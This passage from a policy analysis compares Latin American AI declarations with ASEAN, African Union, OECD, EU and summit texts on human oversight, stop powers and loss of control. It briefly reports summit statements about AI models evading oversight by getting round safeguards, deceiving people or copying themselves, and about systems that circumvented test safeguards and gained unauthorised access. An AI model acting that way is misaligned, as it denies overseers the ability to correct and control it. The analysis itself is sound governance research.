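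## Human supervision in the Santiago Declaration and later Latin American texts

At the October 2023 Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe in Santiago, ministers included human oversight in their list of principles, unlike the African Union's drafters. They named "supervisión y decisión humana" (human supervision and decision) twice but did not define it, and the region's ministers have hardly returned to the subject since.

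### One item in two lists

The Santiago Declaration first mentions human supervision in recital 9, one of fourteen introductory paragraphs that set out the ministers' reasons. The recital lists thirteen principles that the ministers wanted public policies and laws on AI to follow. Human supervision is the eighth, between data protection and information security. It appears again in proclamation 2, on new legal frameworks, as the tenth of fourteen principles.

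A footnote to recital 9 credits the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. Both Santiago lists contain all ten of UNESCO's principles in their original order. The ministers added other items, including accessibility, gender equality and, in the second list, cultural diversity. They did not change the item on supervision, which suggests that they adopted it without much thought.

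UNESCO's *Recomendación sobre la ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2022), the Spanish edition, calls on states to ensure that a person or an existing legal entity bears ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system at every stage of its life. Under the recommendation, human oversight includes inclusive public oversight as well as supervision by individuals. People may choose to cede control to AI in limited contexts for efficiency, but that choice remains theirs, and a system can never replace their final responsibility. As a rule, people should not leave life-or-death decisions to AI systems.

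This principle mostly concerns who is responsible for a system. The benefit ministry in the earlier example could let its screening model reject claims without anyone reading them, provided officials had chosen this arrangement and accepted responsibility for it. People who decide when to cede control can presumably take it back, but neither paragraph requires them to keep the means to do so.

UNESCO's proportionality principle contains a stricter rule. A human should make the final decision when it is irreversible or hard to reverse, or may be a matter of life or death. A lawyer for the household could argue that a month without food money is hard to reverse. Proportionality comes first in both Santiago lists, so it might help claimants more than the item that mentions supervision.

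The ministers promised very little about any of these principles. In proclamation 2, the signatories agreed to begin examining whether they need new legal frameworks and regulatory agendas for AI, and that analysis "debería considerar" (should consider) the principles. They set no deadline and named nobody to receive the results. A government could keep this promise by briefly reviewing its existing laws and concluding that they were enough. UNESCO's Recommendation does not bind governments to do more, because states apply it voluntarily too.

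Proclamation 2 also asks that the analysis seek a balance, but the ministers mention only one side of it, the need to control AI's risks through regulation before harm occurs. The other side is almost certainly innovation, since the next sentence calls for a regional innovation ecosystem. The ministers evidently saw some tension between controlling AI and developing it, but did not say which should take priority.

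In recital 11 of the Santiago Declaration, the ministers described due diligence as a minimum ethical requirement for everyone who designs, develops or uses AI, including private companies. Under the recital, developers and users should look for harmful effects and take measures to prevent, reduce or repair them, in line with domestic law. The recital gives companies a reason to monitor their own systems but creates no regulator to check that they do.

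Recital 10 comes closest to addressing loss of control. The ministers wrote that many scenarios are still "impensados" (not yet thought of), and that governments must analyse possible ones with scientists and inform the public. An AI system that nobody can stop would fit this description, except that many people had already considered that scenario by October 2023. Governments in the region had also called for human control over autonomous weapons in the Belén Communiqué of February 2023.

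### Raw data, autonomy and the researchers' declaration

The ministers went into more detail about development. They devoted separate proclamations to skills, investment, the conditions for innovation and shared computing power, and they called for "soluciones endógenas", or home-grown solutions. Another proclamation addresses harm, making it a priority to monitor AI's effects on workers and to consider forms of protection.

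Proclamation 8 of the Santiago Declaration also comes close to national control as defined earlier. In it, the ministers hoped that their countries could benefit from coordinated positions on AI, with a view to "autonomía e independencia en la toma de decisiones" (autonomy and independence in decision-making) about the technology's development and measures for deploying it in the region. The passage concerns decisions by governments, whereas UNESCO's principle concerns the people who supervise a system.

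However, proclamation 8 is as soft as proclamation 2. The ministers did not explain how a government should refuse a system, change supplier or settle a common position with its neighbours. Their firm decisions, at the end of the declaration, were to deepen the regional dialogue, set up the working group and put Chile in charge of it. The declaration therefore gives more attention to development and autonomy than to supervision, but commits its signatories to hardly more on those subjects.

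In recital 2, the ministers wanted people in the region to take part in research and development, "no sólo como meros productores de datos en bruto" (not only as mere producers of raw data) or of cheap manual annotations. A footnote credits the Montevideo Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and its Impact in Latin America, dated 10 March 2023. AI researchers wrote that declaration, which is different from the one ministers approved in the same city in October 2024.

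The researchers presented their declaration at Khipu, a conference for Latin America's AI community. Fundación Vía Libre (2023), an Argentine digital rights group, reported that more than a hundred specialists supported it. Signatories included Latin American researchers such as Luciana Benotti and Federico Lecumberry, and well-known computer scientists from elsewhere, including Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell. The declaration's first sentence acknowledges both AI's productive potential and the risks of its unreflective growth. El Dipló's *Automatización y dependencia* (2023) also quotes that sentence.

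The ministers took the passage on raw data almost word for word from a declaration by Latin American researchers, and another footnote credits the same declaration for a passage on respecting cultural differences. Their warning that developing countries are absent from global technology governance is adapted from the UN Secretary-General's roadmap for digital cooperation. The region's governments therefore did not originate the raw data passage, the warning or the item on supervision, although the first two are among the lines that sound most like their own.

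The ministers left out the researchers' call for instruments to prevent, detect early and "even suspend" the implementation of technologies whose risks are unacceptable. Suspension could mean halting a project before launch or withdrawing a system already in use, and the researchers did not limit it to either. They probably had in mind systems such as facial recognition in public places, which Fundación Vía Libre mentioned in its report. But "unacceptable" risks would also include loss of control, a danger that Russell has warned about for years.

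The Santiago Declaration includes none of this, although it borrows from the researchers' text twice. A plausible explanation is that suspending a technology demands more of a government than considering principles, since someone has to decide which risks are unacceptable and be ready to act against a company or a ministry.

The ministers also softened the researchers' language on sovereignty. The researchers had called it fundamental to strengthen Latin American countries' sovereignty over AI strategy and regulation, but the ministers wrote of autonomy and independence and did not use the word "sovereignty". If they had dropped the passage on suspension simply because they put sovereignty ahead of human control, they would have had reason to keep the researchers' wording on sovereignty.

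A month later, four of the Santiago signatories agreed on more specific language through MERCOSUR, a South American trade bloc whose active members were then Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay. Their *Declaración de Ministros y Altas Autoridades sobre Derechos Humanos* (2023), from a meeting in Brasília on 24 November, contains seventeen principles. The sixth, whose title includes "Control Humano", is that AI systems should be designed to allow adequate supervision, in accordance with each country's rules.

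A design requirement applies to the developer as well as the ministry that uses the system, and it applies before any harm occurs. This would help with the rented screening model, whose faults the ministry cannot inspect or repair alone. But the stated purpose of human control in MERCOSUR's principle is to make decisions comprehensible to the people they affect, and a supervisor could understand every decision and still be unable to halt the system.

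MERCOSUR's human rights officials also committed their governments to promoting accessible complaint channels. They wanted employers that manage staff by algorithm to explain how the system recruits, assigns work and informs dismissals, so that unions can negotiate over it. They were less demanding on facial recognition, asking for privacy and for tools without racial bias, but not for police forces to suspend use until those conditions were met.

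The same governments thus wrote more carefully about human control when human rights officials drafted the text. Science ministries, whose job is to promote research and innovation, had led the work in Santiago. A text's treatment of oversight may depend as much on which officials write it as on the country's level of development, although two declarations are too few to establish this.

### Cartagena, Montevideo and Santo Domingo

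Ministers from the region have approved three more declarations on AI since the Santiago Declaration. Montevideo and Santo Domingo hosted the second and third official summits on the ethics of AI. Colombia held its own ministerial summit in Cartagena shortly before the Montevideo summit, partly to prepare for the UN talks on the Global Digital Compact.

| Summit | Governments | Human supervision | Autonomy or sovereignty | Regional body |
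|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago, October 2023 | 20 | Named in two lists | "Autonomy and independence" in decisions | Working group, to prepare a council |
| Cartagena, August 2024 | 17 | None in points 5.1 to 5.15 | Regional interests in global rules | Existing working group |
| Montevideo, October 2024 | 15 | Only through references to UNESCO's Recommendation | "Digital sovereignty" | Working group as a permanent forum |
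| Santo Domingo, June 2026 | More than 20 | None among the planned products | The word "sovereignty" is absent | Working group as the permanent coordinating body |

The *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) is mainly about building AI industries and teaching people to use AI. The ministers repeatedly asked for safe, ethical and responsible AI without explaining how to ensure this. Their most ambitious promise was to exchange good practices on general-purpose and advanced models in Spanish and Portuguese, with training data that reflects the region's cultures and languages. A government that helps build such a model becomes responsible for testing it and, if necessary, withdrawing it, and the good practices could have included both.

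In Cartagena, the ministers also asked that any international framework for AI help close gaps in access, talent, data, infrastructure and regulatory capacity. The last of these matters for oversight because officials need regulatory capacity to supervise companies. Asking for it was more practical than adding another principle would have been.

The *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024) puts more weight on national control. Its preamble emphasises "the power of each country to establish its policies" according to its own interests and circumstances, while recognising the need for regional and global governance. The ministers described their new roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's "digital sovereignty" and development. Their only reference to future dangers is a general mention of "current and potential risks" throughout the life of AI technologies.

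This is the ministerial text that best fits the claim that governments put sovereignty first, since it mentions sovereignty and development in the same clause and does not mention human supervision. But the accompanying *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) is more mixed. It lists eleven products under five headings (governance and regulation, skills and work, vulnerable groups, the environment, and infrastructure), nearly all due within twelve months.

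Two of the products continue the analysis that the Santiago signatories had promised. One maps the region's existing AI rules and how they are changing. The other is a method for designing regulatory proposals and supervising compliance with them, with help from UNESCO and CAF, the development bank, for countries that want it. Supervising compliance is institutional oversight, and a regulator with a tested method could do more for a claimant than one with a list of principles. Some governments were already acting on their own, including Brazil, Chile and Peru, which had national laws or bills.

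A third product is a study of racism and discrimination in public security, one of the uses of AI where human review matters most, since a police officer who trusts a false match can arrest the wrong person. But the roadmap frames the problem as bias. A study could find that a system is equally accurate for every group without settling whether officers should be able to overrule it or who could order a police force to switch it off.

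In practice, the roadmap did little more for development than for human review, on which it set no rule. It described acquiring high-performance computing as "of vital importance" for the region, but proposed only a study of demand. It allowed more than twelve months for guidelines on data for training algorithms.

The third ethics summit took place on 25 and 26 June 2026, more than twenty months after Montevideo and well after the roadmap's twelve months had ended. The ministers in Montevideo had agreed to meet every year, and the organisers had planned to hold the third summit in Santo Domingo on 2 and 3 October 2025, according to Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025).

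The new roadmap for 2026 and 2027 keeps the same five headings. OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) describes it as a move from planning to implementation and lists the main products:

- a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI
- a playbook for responding quickly to disinformation
- an online course on gender and AI
- a regional standard for data infrastructure
- studies and workshops on technological infrastructure and data sandboxes

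None of them covers human review of decisions, the power to stop a system, or loss of control. That omission was harder to excuse by June 2026 than in 2023, because AI agents had become much more capable and companies were using them widely.

The playbook on disinformation shows that the ministers could plan for fast-moving harm. A playbook sets out in advance who detects a problem, who tells whom and what each agency does next. A ministry would need the same if an AI agent began to alter its records. But a group of disinformation specialists would monitor what people publish with AI, and might never see an agent that misbehaved inside a government database.

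In *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), published by the science news service SciDev.Net, Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America, said that AI often spreads faster than institutions can learn to regulate it. She said this particularly exposes women, indigenous and Afro-Caribbean communities, informal workers and children. Burbano wanted to judge the roadmap by how many countries turn it into public policy, rather than by the number of documents. This is a sensible test, and oversight could pass it through national policy even if no regional declaration mentioned it.

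Aruba's minister, Gerlien Croes, attended the summit, and the Government of Aruba announced in *The Ministry of Kingdom Relations, Education, Youth, Innovation and Sport launches process* (2026) that Aruba would draft a national strategic plan for AI. It is unclear whether the plan will provide for human supervision, since the roadmap includes no product on the subject for the plan's drafters to copy.

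Lecumberry, who had signed the researchers' declaration three years earlier, told SciDev.Net that the word "sovereignty" was missing from the Santo Domingo agreement. Lecumberry uses the word to mean using knowledge generated by and for the region, which is closer to development than to a government's power over suppliers. Benotti, another signatory, warned that schools and media outlets can validate disinformation if they adopt AI tools carelessly. That is a problem of human oversight where the tools are used, although neither researcher complained that supervision was missing.

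The text that ministers produced in Santo Domingo gives prominence to neither sovereignty nor human supervision. The language of sovereignty disappeared between Montevideo and Santo Domingo, and nothing on supervision replaced it. Governments that say less about sovereignty therefore do not necessarily say more about supervision.

### From council to working group

The Santiago working group was supposed to prepare an intergovernmental council on AI, but the council has not been created. In Cartagena, the ministers mentioned the working group but not the council. In Montevideo, they again left out the council, but they made the group a forum for permanent dialogue, asked it to write its own terms of reference and thanked UNESCO and CAF for offering to serve as its technical secretariat. According to the OECD, the Santo Domingo Declaration makes the group the permanent coordinating body, responsible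 for monitoring the roadmap and updating its products.

In effect, the working group replaced the council it was meant to create, and none of the ministerial texts explains why. A council would have needed agreement on members, powers and money, while a working group can begin with a contact person in each ministry and can change chair easily. Uruguay took over from Chile in 2024, and the Dominican Republic took the presidency for 2026 and 2027, as DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported.

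The changing attendance suggests that a fixed membership would have been hard to establish. Only ten governments are on all three lists for Santiago, Cartagena and Montevideo: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Honduras, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. Mexico was in Santiago and Montevideo but not Cartagena. Argentina was in Santiago and Cartagena but is not on the list for Montevideo in OECD's *AI initiatives from The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization*.

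The loss to human oversight is limited, because the Santiago ministers gave the council one purpose, to strengthen the region's capabilities in AI, and never proposed that it inspect systems, hear complaints or order anyone to stop using a system. A council of ministers might have become a place to negotiate such powers, or it might have met every year without doing so.

It would have mattered more for national control. In October 2023, Radio Nuevo Mundo reported that CAF wanted the region to make AI policy "como un bloque" (as a bloc). A bloc could ask a foreign supplier for contract terms that Honduras or Jamaica would struggle to obtain alone, such as notice before an update or a right to suspend the service. The working group can coordinate positions, but it buys nothing, so suppliers have little reason to make concessions to it.

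Governments have also pursued sovereignty through other forums. Ibero-American ministers meeting in Madrid launched an AI alliance on 3 November 2026 to promote responsible, safe and people-centred AI and strengthen the region's digital, cultural and linguistic sovereignty. Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026) reported that Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from the agreement. Both had signed the Santiago Declaration three years earlier, and both belong to MERCOSUR, whose human rights officials had endorsed human control of AI.

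A month later, 24 countries approved the eLAC2028 digital agenda in São Paulo, with Brazil as chair and support from the UN's economic commission for the region. According to La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026), they want the region to produce value of its own rather than only consume technology. The researchers in Montevideo had asked for much the same in their March 2023 declaration, where they also asked governments to be ready to suspend dangerous systems.

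## What other regions' texts say and what the same governments sign elsewhere

The African Union's strategy and the Santiago Declaration do not discuss loss of control, and ASEAN described it in 2025 but left it for later. Comparable texts from richer countries mostly do not deal with it better. The OECD's AI principles leave the subject out, and the EU's 2019 guidelines give it one short passage about hypothetical concerns. Richer countries' texts are clearer, however, about the power to stop a faulty system. Some of the governments behind the regional frameworks have also signed international statements that describe loss of control more plainly than the frameworks do.

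### Voluntary principles from richer countries

The fairest comparison is with other texts that create no legal duties, such as the AI principles that the OECD's members adopted in 2019. The OECD dates their latest revision to a ministerial meeting on 3 May 2024. In 2019 the members asked for safeguards such as a capacity for "human determination", a phrase they replaced in 2024 with "human agency and oversight", according to Digital Policy Alert. Under the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the safeguards should also address misuse, whether deliberate or not, and uses outside a system's intended purpose.

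The ministers made a more important change to the safety principle. The OECD now wants mechanisms to "override, repair, and/or decommission" a system safely if it risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. This includes the power to stop a system entirely, because decommissioning removes it rather than correcting one output. The principle does not settle who should hold that power. In the earlier example of the benefit ministry, the company abroad could decommission its model for every customer, while the ministry could only stop using it.

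The phrase "undesired behaviour" in the OECD principles is broad enough to include a system that works around its restrictions. But the OECD's members assumed that overriding and decommissioning would work, and they gave no advice for a system that resisted either. The principles, like the AU's strategy, therefore don't address loss of control.

Two of the three frameworks predate the OECD's revised safety wording. The Santiago ministers met six months before the revision. ASEAN's ministers endorsed their Guide three months before it, so ASEAN asked for a way to intervene in unsafe systems before the OECD did. The African Union has less excuse for including nothing similar in its strategy, because its officials and drafters met the OECD in March 2024 and its Executive Council approved the strategy eleven weeks after the revision.

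Seven of the twenty Santiago signatories had also accepted the OECD's principles by December 2023. Four are OECD members, and the Austrian Federal Chancellery lists the other three, Argentina, Brazil and Peru, among the non-members that had adhered by then, along with Egypt and Singapore. The seven governments had no objection in principle to human oversight, and they included it in both of the Santiago lists.

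In Europe, the closest equivalent to the ASEAN Guide is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in April 2019. The first of its seven requirements is human agency and oversight, and it distinguishes three arrangements for oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene during the system's design and monitors it in operation. With a human in command, a person oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

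ASEAN's first two levels of human oversight are close to the European ones, but its third leaves humans out of the loop. The third arrangement in the European guidelines puts a person above the system who can withdraw it even when nobody reviews its decisions. ASEAN's Guide lists the European guidelines among the works that informed it, so its drafters had access to this idea.

The experts also asked companies, in a checklist, whether they had a stop button or another procedure for safely aborting an operation. They discussed "longer-term concerns" as well, noting in a footnote that some people count artificial general intelligence and superintelligence among these, while many others think such systems unrealistic. They recommended reassessing the subject regularly because the possible impact was large. ASEAN's 2025 supplement, published six years later, takes much the same position and describes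 more fully how misalignment might cause harm.

### How much more a statute demands

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, so the article would cover the benefit ministry's screening model.

The company would have to design the model so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people the ministry assigns to the task must be able to do five things:

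- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

A separate article requires the ministry to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, though the EU or a member state can exempt the police and border authorities where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

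ASEAN's Guide covers most of the list, including the warning about automation bias. The Act also divides duties between the company and the ministry, requires someone to build a stop function, and sets a fine for leaving it out. It requires the person overseeing the system to have authority as well, so a caseworker who spots a wrong refusal but needs a manager's permission to reverse it would not meet the requirement.

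Article 14 still leaves some of the problems from earlier sections unsolved. It ties oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but does not limit caseloads or require a person to read every file, so a trained official who handles two hundred claims a day might still satisfy the letter of the law. A stop button is also of little use to a ministry that no longer has the caseworkers to do the model's work.

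The EU's human oversight requirement also does not yet apply to anyone. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Commission argued that technical standards were late and that companies needed relief from regulatory burdens, so economic considerations have delayed human oversight in Europe too. However, EU data protection law already lets people contest some fully automated decisions, so European claimants are better protected than those who have only a voluntary guide.

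The Act deals with loss of control separately from Article 14. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among these risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 names this as a risk that signatories agree to assess. This is much more than any of the three regional frameworks contains, and it took the EU five years to get this far from one passage in its ethics guidelines.

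Han-Wei Liu's work on Southeast Asia gives reason not to treat the Act as a standard that others have failed to meet. In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Liu compares Vietnam's AI statute, Thailand's draft, Malaysia's proposal and Singapore's approach, and finds that none reproduces the EU's framework. Liu also argues that having a dedicated AI act is not a reliable measure of a country's capacity to govern AI, since Singapore may govern it credibly with capable regulators and existing laws. Article 14 is therefore better compared with a national law such as Vietnam's, and the ASEAN Guide with the European guidelines of 2019.

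### The texts compared

In the table below, "required" means that a text directs someone to do something, "mentioned" means that it names the subject or suggests it as an option, and "absent" means that it does neither. Only the AI Act's requirements are legally enforceable. The marks don't reflect how much a text says about a subject, so four words in a Santiago list and a whole component of the ASEAN Guide can be only one grade apart.

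| Text | Decision oversight | Power to stop | Institutional oversight | Loss of control | Development | National control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago Declaration (2023) | Mentioned: "supervisión y decisión humana", recital 9 and proclamation 2 | Absent | Absent: recital 11 asks for due diligence, with no supervisor | Absent: recital 10 refers only to scenarios not yet thought of | Required: proclamations on skills, investment and computing power | Mentioned: "autonomía e independencia", proclamation 8 |
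| ASEAN Guide (2024) | Required: component on the level of human involvement | Mentioned: people can intervene or the system can "safely disengage itself" | Mentioned: ethics boards inside companies | Absent | Required: recommendations on skills, start-ups and research | Absent: only respect for local norms |
| African Union strategy (2024) | Mentioned: summary of Resolution 473 | Absent | Required: independent institutions and public registers | Absent: "existential risks" appear once, unexplained | Required: Local First | Mentioned: countries that "self-manage their data and AI" |
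| ASEAN generative AI guide (2025) | Required: the 2024 levels still apply | Mentioned: the 2024 principle still applies | Mentioned: incident reporting and testing, as areas to explore | Mentioned: section 2.2, for "future consideration" | Mentioned: AI for the public good | Absent: only benchmarks for local languages and values |
| EU Ethics Guidelines (2019) | Required: human agency and oversight, the first requirement | Mentioned: checklist question about a stop button | Required: public enforcers must be able to exercise oversight | Mentioned: "longer-term concerns" | Mentioned: societal and environmental well-being | Absent |
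| OECD AI principles (2024) | Required: principle 1.2, "capacity for human agency and oversight" | Required: principle 1.4, override, repair or decommission | Mentioned: governments should review their rules | Absent: "undesired behaviour" comes nearest | Required: principle 1.1, inclusive growth and sustainable development | Absent |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Required: Article 14, disregard, override or reverse an output | Required: Article 14, stop button | Required: national regulators and the EU's AI Office | Mentioned: recital 110, with duties for the largest models | Mentioned: sandboxes and help for small firms | Required: foreign suppliers must meet the rules to sell in the EU |

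Every text in the table covers development. The OECD's first principle is about inclusive growth, so poorer countries are not the only ones to list economic benefit first. The OECD, the AU, the Santiago ministers and ASEAN's first Guide all leave out loss of control, so that omission is not limited to poorer countries either. ASEAN's second guide covers loss of control more fully than the EU's voluntary guidelines did.

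The regional texts look weaker on the power to stop an AI system. The OECD asks for this power and the EU made it law, but the AU and the Santiago ministers left it out. For a ministry today, that omission is more serious than leaving out uncontrollable AI, because rented screening models already fail in ordinary ways.

The column on national control is harder to interpret. Among these texts, only the AU's and Santiago's express a wish for such control. The EU already exercises it through the AI Act, because a company in California or Shenzhen has to meet European rules before it sells a high-risk system there. Governments that can already set terms have less need to write about sovereignty. Treating references to sovereignty as a sign of misplaced priorities would then partly be blaming weaker states for asking for what the EU has.

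### What the same governments signed at summits

The UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted later ones. Governments from the three regions put their names to several of the resulting texts, as well as to others outside the series:

- Bletchley, November 2023: the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore; Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda; Brazil and Chile.
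- Seoul, May 2024: the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names the same six Asian and African countries, with Chile and Mexico.
- BRICS, July 2025: Indonesia, Egypt, Ethiopia, South Africa and Brazil belong to this group of large emerging economies, and Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba endorsed its AI statement as partner countries.
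- New Delhi, February 2026: India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar, the Philippines and Singapore; Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania; Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Guyana, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago.

The governments at Bletchley warned of substantial risks from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that EU legislators later put in their recital. They saw potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or not. They said that developers of the most capable systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

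The ministers in Seoul were more exact, recognising that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Capability and propensity are different problems, since a model may be able to deceive its operators and never do so, or try to and fail. They also called for more evidence about highly capable agents and for safeguards such as "the capacity for meaningful human oversight". Two and a half years later, their description of loss of control is still better than any in the regional frameworks.

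The Seoul statement is weaker on ordinary oversight. In its section on innovation, the ministers welcomed "automated procedures" that make public services easier to use, and they named welfare among the areas that would benefit. That section does not call for a person to review refusals. A government could sign the statement and be concerned about self-copying models, yet still run the benefit ministry from the earlier example without caseworkers.

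Chile's position seems to change from one summit to another. It hosted the Santiago summit, where ministers wrote about scenarios nobody had yet thought of. About a week later it joined the Bletchley Declaration, which describes one such scenario. Chile's view of AI cannot have changed much in a week, so the difference more likely reflects the hosts' agendas. Britain had called its summit to discuss the most advanced AI systems, while Chile wanted a regional programme.

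The Seoul wording on systems that evade oversight did not carry over into the African Union or Latin American texts. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed in Seoul eight weeks before the AU's Executive Council approved a strategy with no passage on such systems. Chile and Mexico also signed, and five months later both approved the Montevideo text, which includes human supervision only through UNESCO's Recommendation. ASEAN is the exception. Eight months after Seoul, its ministers adopted the supplement that describes loss of control. The summit may have influenced it, though Singapore's work on generative AI is at least as likely a source.

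These signatures are limited evidence about the regions. The British government chose whom to invite to Bletchley, so a country's absence from the signatories does not mean it refused to sign. Of the 85 governments behind the regional frameworks when their ministers approved them, nine signed at Bletchley, Seoul or both. Most African countries had no part in either text.

### Two texts from the Global South

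India's summit in February 2026 had far wider participation and a very different result. Its declaration does not contain the words "oversight", "control" or "risk". The endorsers agreed to respect national sovereignty and took note of voluntary platforms for sharing AI tools, skills and research. On security, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

The New Delhi Declaration does not prove that the Global South puts development and sovereignty first, because its 92 endorsers include the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and the EU. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 endorsers at the time and said the week delivered less in binding commitments than in investment. The declaration leaves out the word "control", but this does not show that its endorsers are indifferent to control, since they include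 Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit.

The BRICS leaders' statement on AI is better evidence, because emerging economies wrote it for themselves. The leaders adopted it at their July 2025 summit in Rio, separately from the *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), which gives the summit's theme as strengthening cooperation in the Global South. Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba also backed the AI statement, according to D'Auria, writing for the Brazilian presidency. In it, the BRICS leaders describe digital sovereignty and the right to development as "central" to global AI governance, and promise to prioritise human supervision, with "ultimate authority and oversight from humans". The claim that such governments mention sovereignty and development but forget human oversight is therefore false of this text.

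They called for a prudent approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The danger they named was that AGI controlled by a few actors could deepen inequality and create new technological dependence.

Brazil, Indonesia, China and India had all joined the Bletchley Declaration less than two years earlier, so they knew about the concern over loss of control. The BRICS leaders nonetheless seem to have put the concentration of power ahead of it in their own text. Their general promise to address "both immediate and long-term risks" leaves room for addressing loss of control, but they let each country do so according to its national policies. They opened their next joint declaration on AI similarly in September 2026, presenting AI as an immense opportunity for growth and sustainable development, as Xinhua reported in Guangming Online's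 *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026).

### Human control of weapons

The BRICS statement covers only non-military AI. So does ASEAN's Guide, apart from some dual-use applications. Both leave out military AI, the field in which governments from these regions have demanded human control most firmly.

Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023 to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Their Belén Communiqué stressed the need for meaningful human control and called for urgent negotiation of a legally binding treaty with both prohibitions and regulations. West African governments adopted a similar text, the Freetown Communiqué, in Sierra Leone in April 2024. The African human rights commission had already asked for meaningful human control in Resolution 473. ASEAN's defence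 ministers have been more cautious, and their joint statement of February 2025 is about cooperation on AI in the defence sector.

The Belén and Freetown texts are non-binding, but they call for binding law. Eight months after Belén, the Santiago ministers did not call for binding law on civilian AI. This difference weakens any general claim that governments in these regions neglect human control, because they wanted it for machines that might kill people.

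These governments were still mostly worried about something other than loss of control. A weapon that attacks the wrong people may be following its commander's orders, and the governments want a person to make or supervise the decision to use force. But a treaty requiring meaningful human control would also rule out a weapon that ignored an order to stand down. Civilian texts could have used the phrase "meaningful human control" without giving anything up.

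### The calls of late 2026

The newest statements are the most direct. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), joined by the leaders of eighteen other countries and the European Commission. The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and cited recent systems that had circumvented test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Kenya's William Ruto, South Africa's Cyril Ramaphosa and Singapore's Lawrence Wong signed. No Latin American leader was on the list as of 21 September, when it was still open to others.

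The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing, with independent evaluators, before they deploy a model. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. They also wanted to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in countries' access to AI's benefits, and to give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This addresses the old complaint about who makes the rules, which may help explain why the presidents of Kenya and South Africa could sign.

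Wong went beyond the signature the next day, writing in a social media post that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", as quoted in AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). He argued that effective safeguards need international cooperation because AI's risks cross borders. On the same day, US President Donald Trump took the opposite position at the UN General Assembly, calling warnings about AI safety a hoax and saying he would not stifle growth.

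Singapore's view is influential in ASEAN, which the country chairs in 2027, but it cannot represent the whole region. Indonesia and the Philippines joined the Bletchley and Seoul texts but were not on the September list, nor were ASEAN's other members.

A smaller group signed a more detailed text in Paris on 9 November 2026. According to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine governments and nine companies agreed to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with attention to growing autonomy, misalignment and "loss of control". Developers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, committed to building fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. The commitment covers only operations "within their control", so it does not apply to copies of a freely released model that other people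 run.

Sierra Leone was the only signatory from the three regions on the Paris list. It is among the poorest countries in the world, trains no frontier models and had hosted the Freetown conference on autonomous weapons two years before. Its signature counts against the view that poorer countries cannot concern themselves with loss of control, though it does not refute the idea that they must put development first. Kenya, South Africa and Singapore had signed the September call but are not on the Paris list.

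### How much a signature is worth

A government can sign such texts without changing its position. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the United States endorsed the Delhi declaration in February 2026 even though its representative, Michael Kratsios, repeated in New Delhi that same week that the country totally rejects global governance of AI. Rwanda's signature in Seoul need not mean much either.

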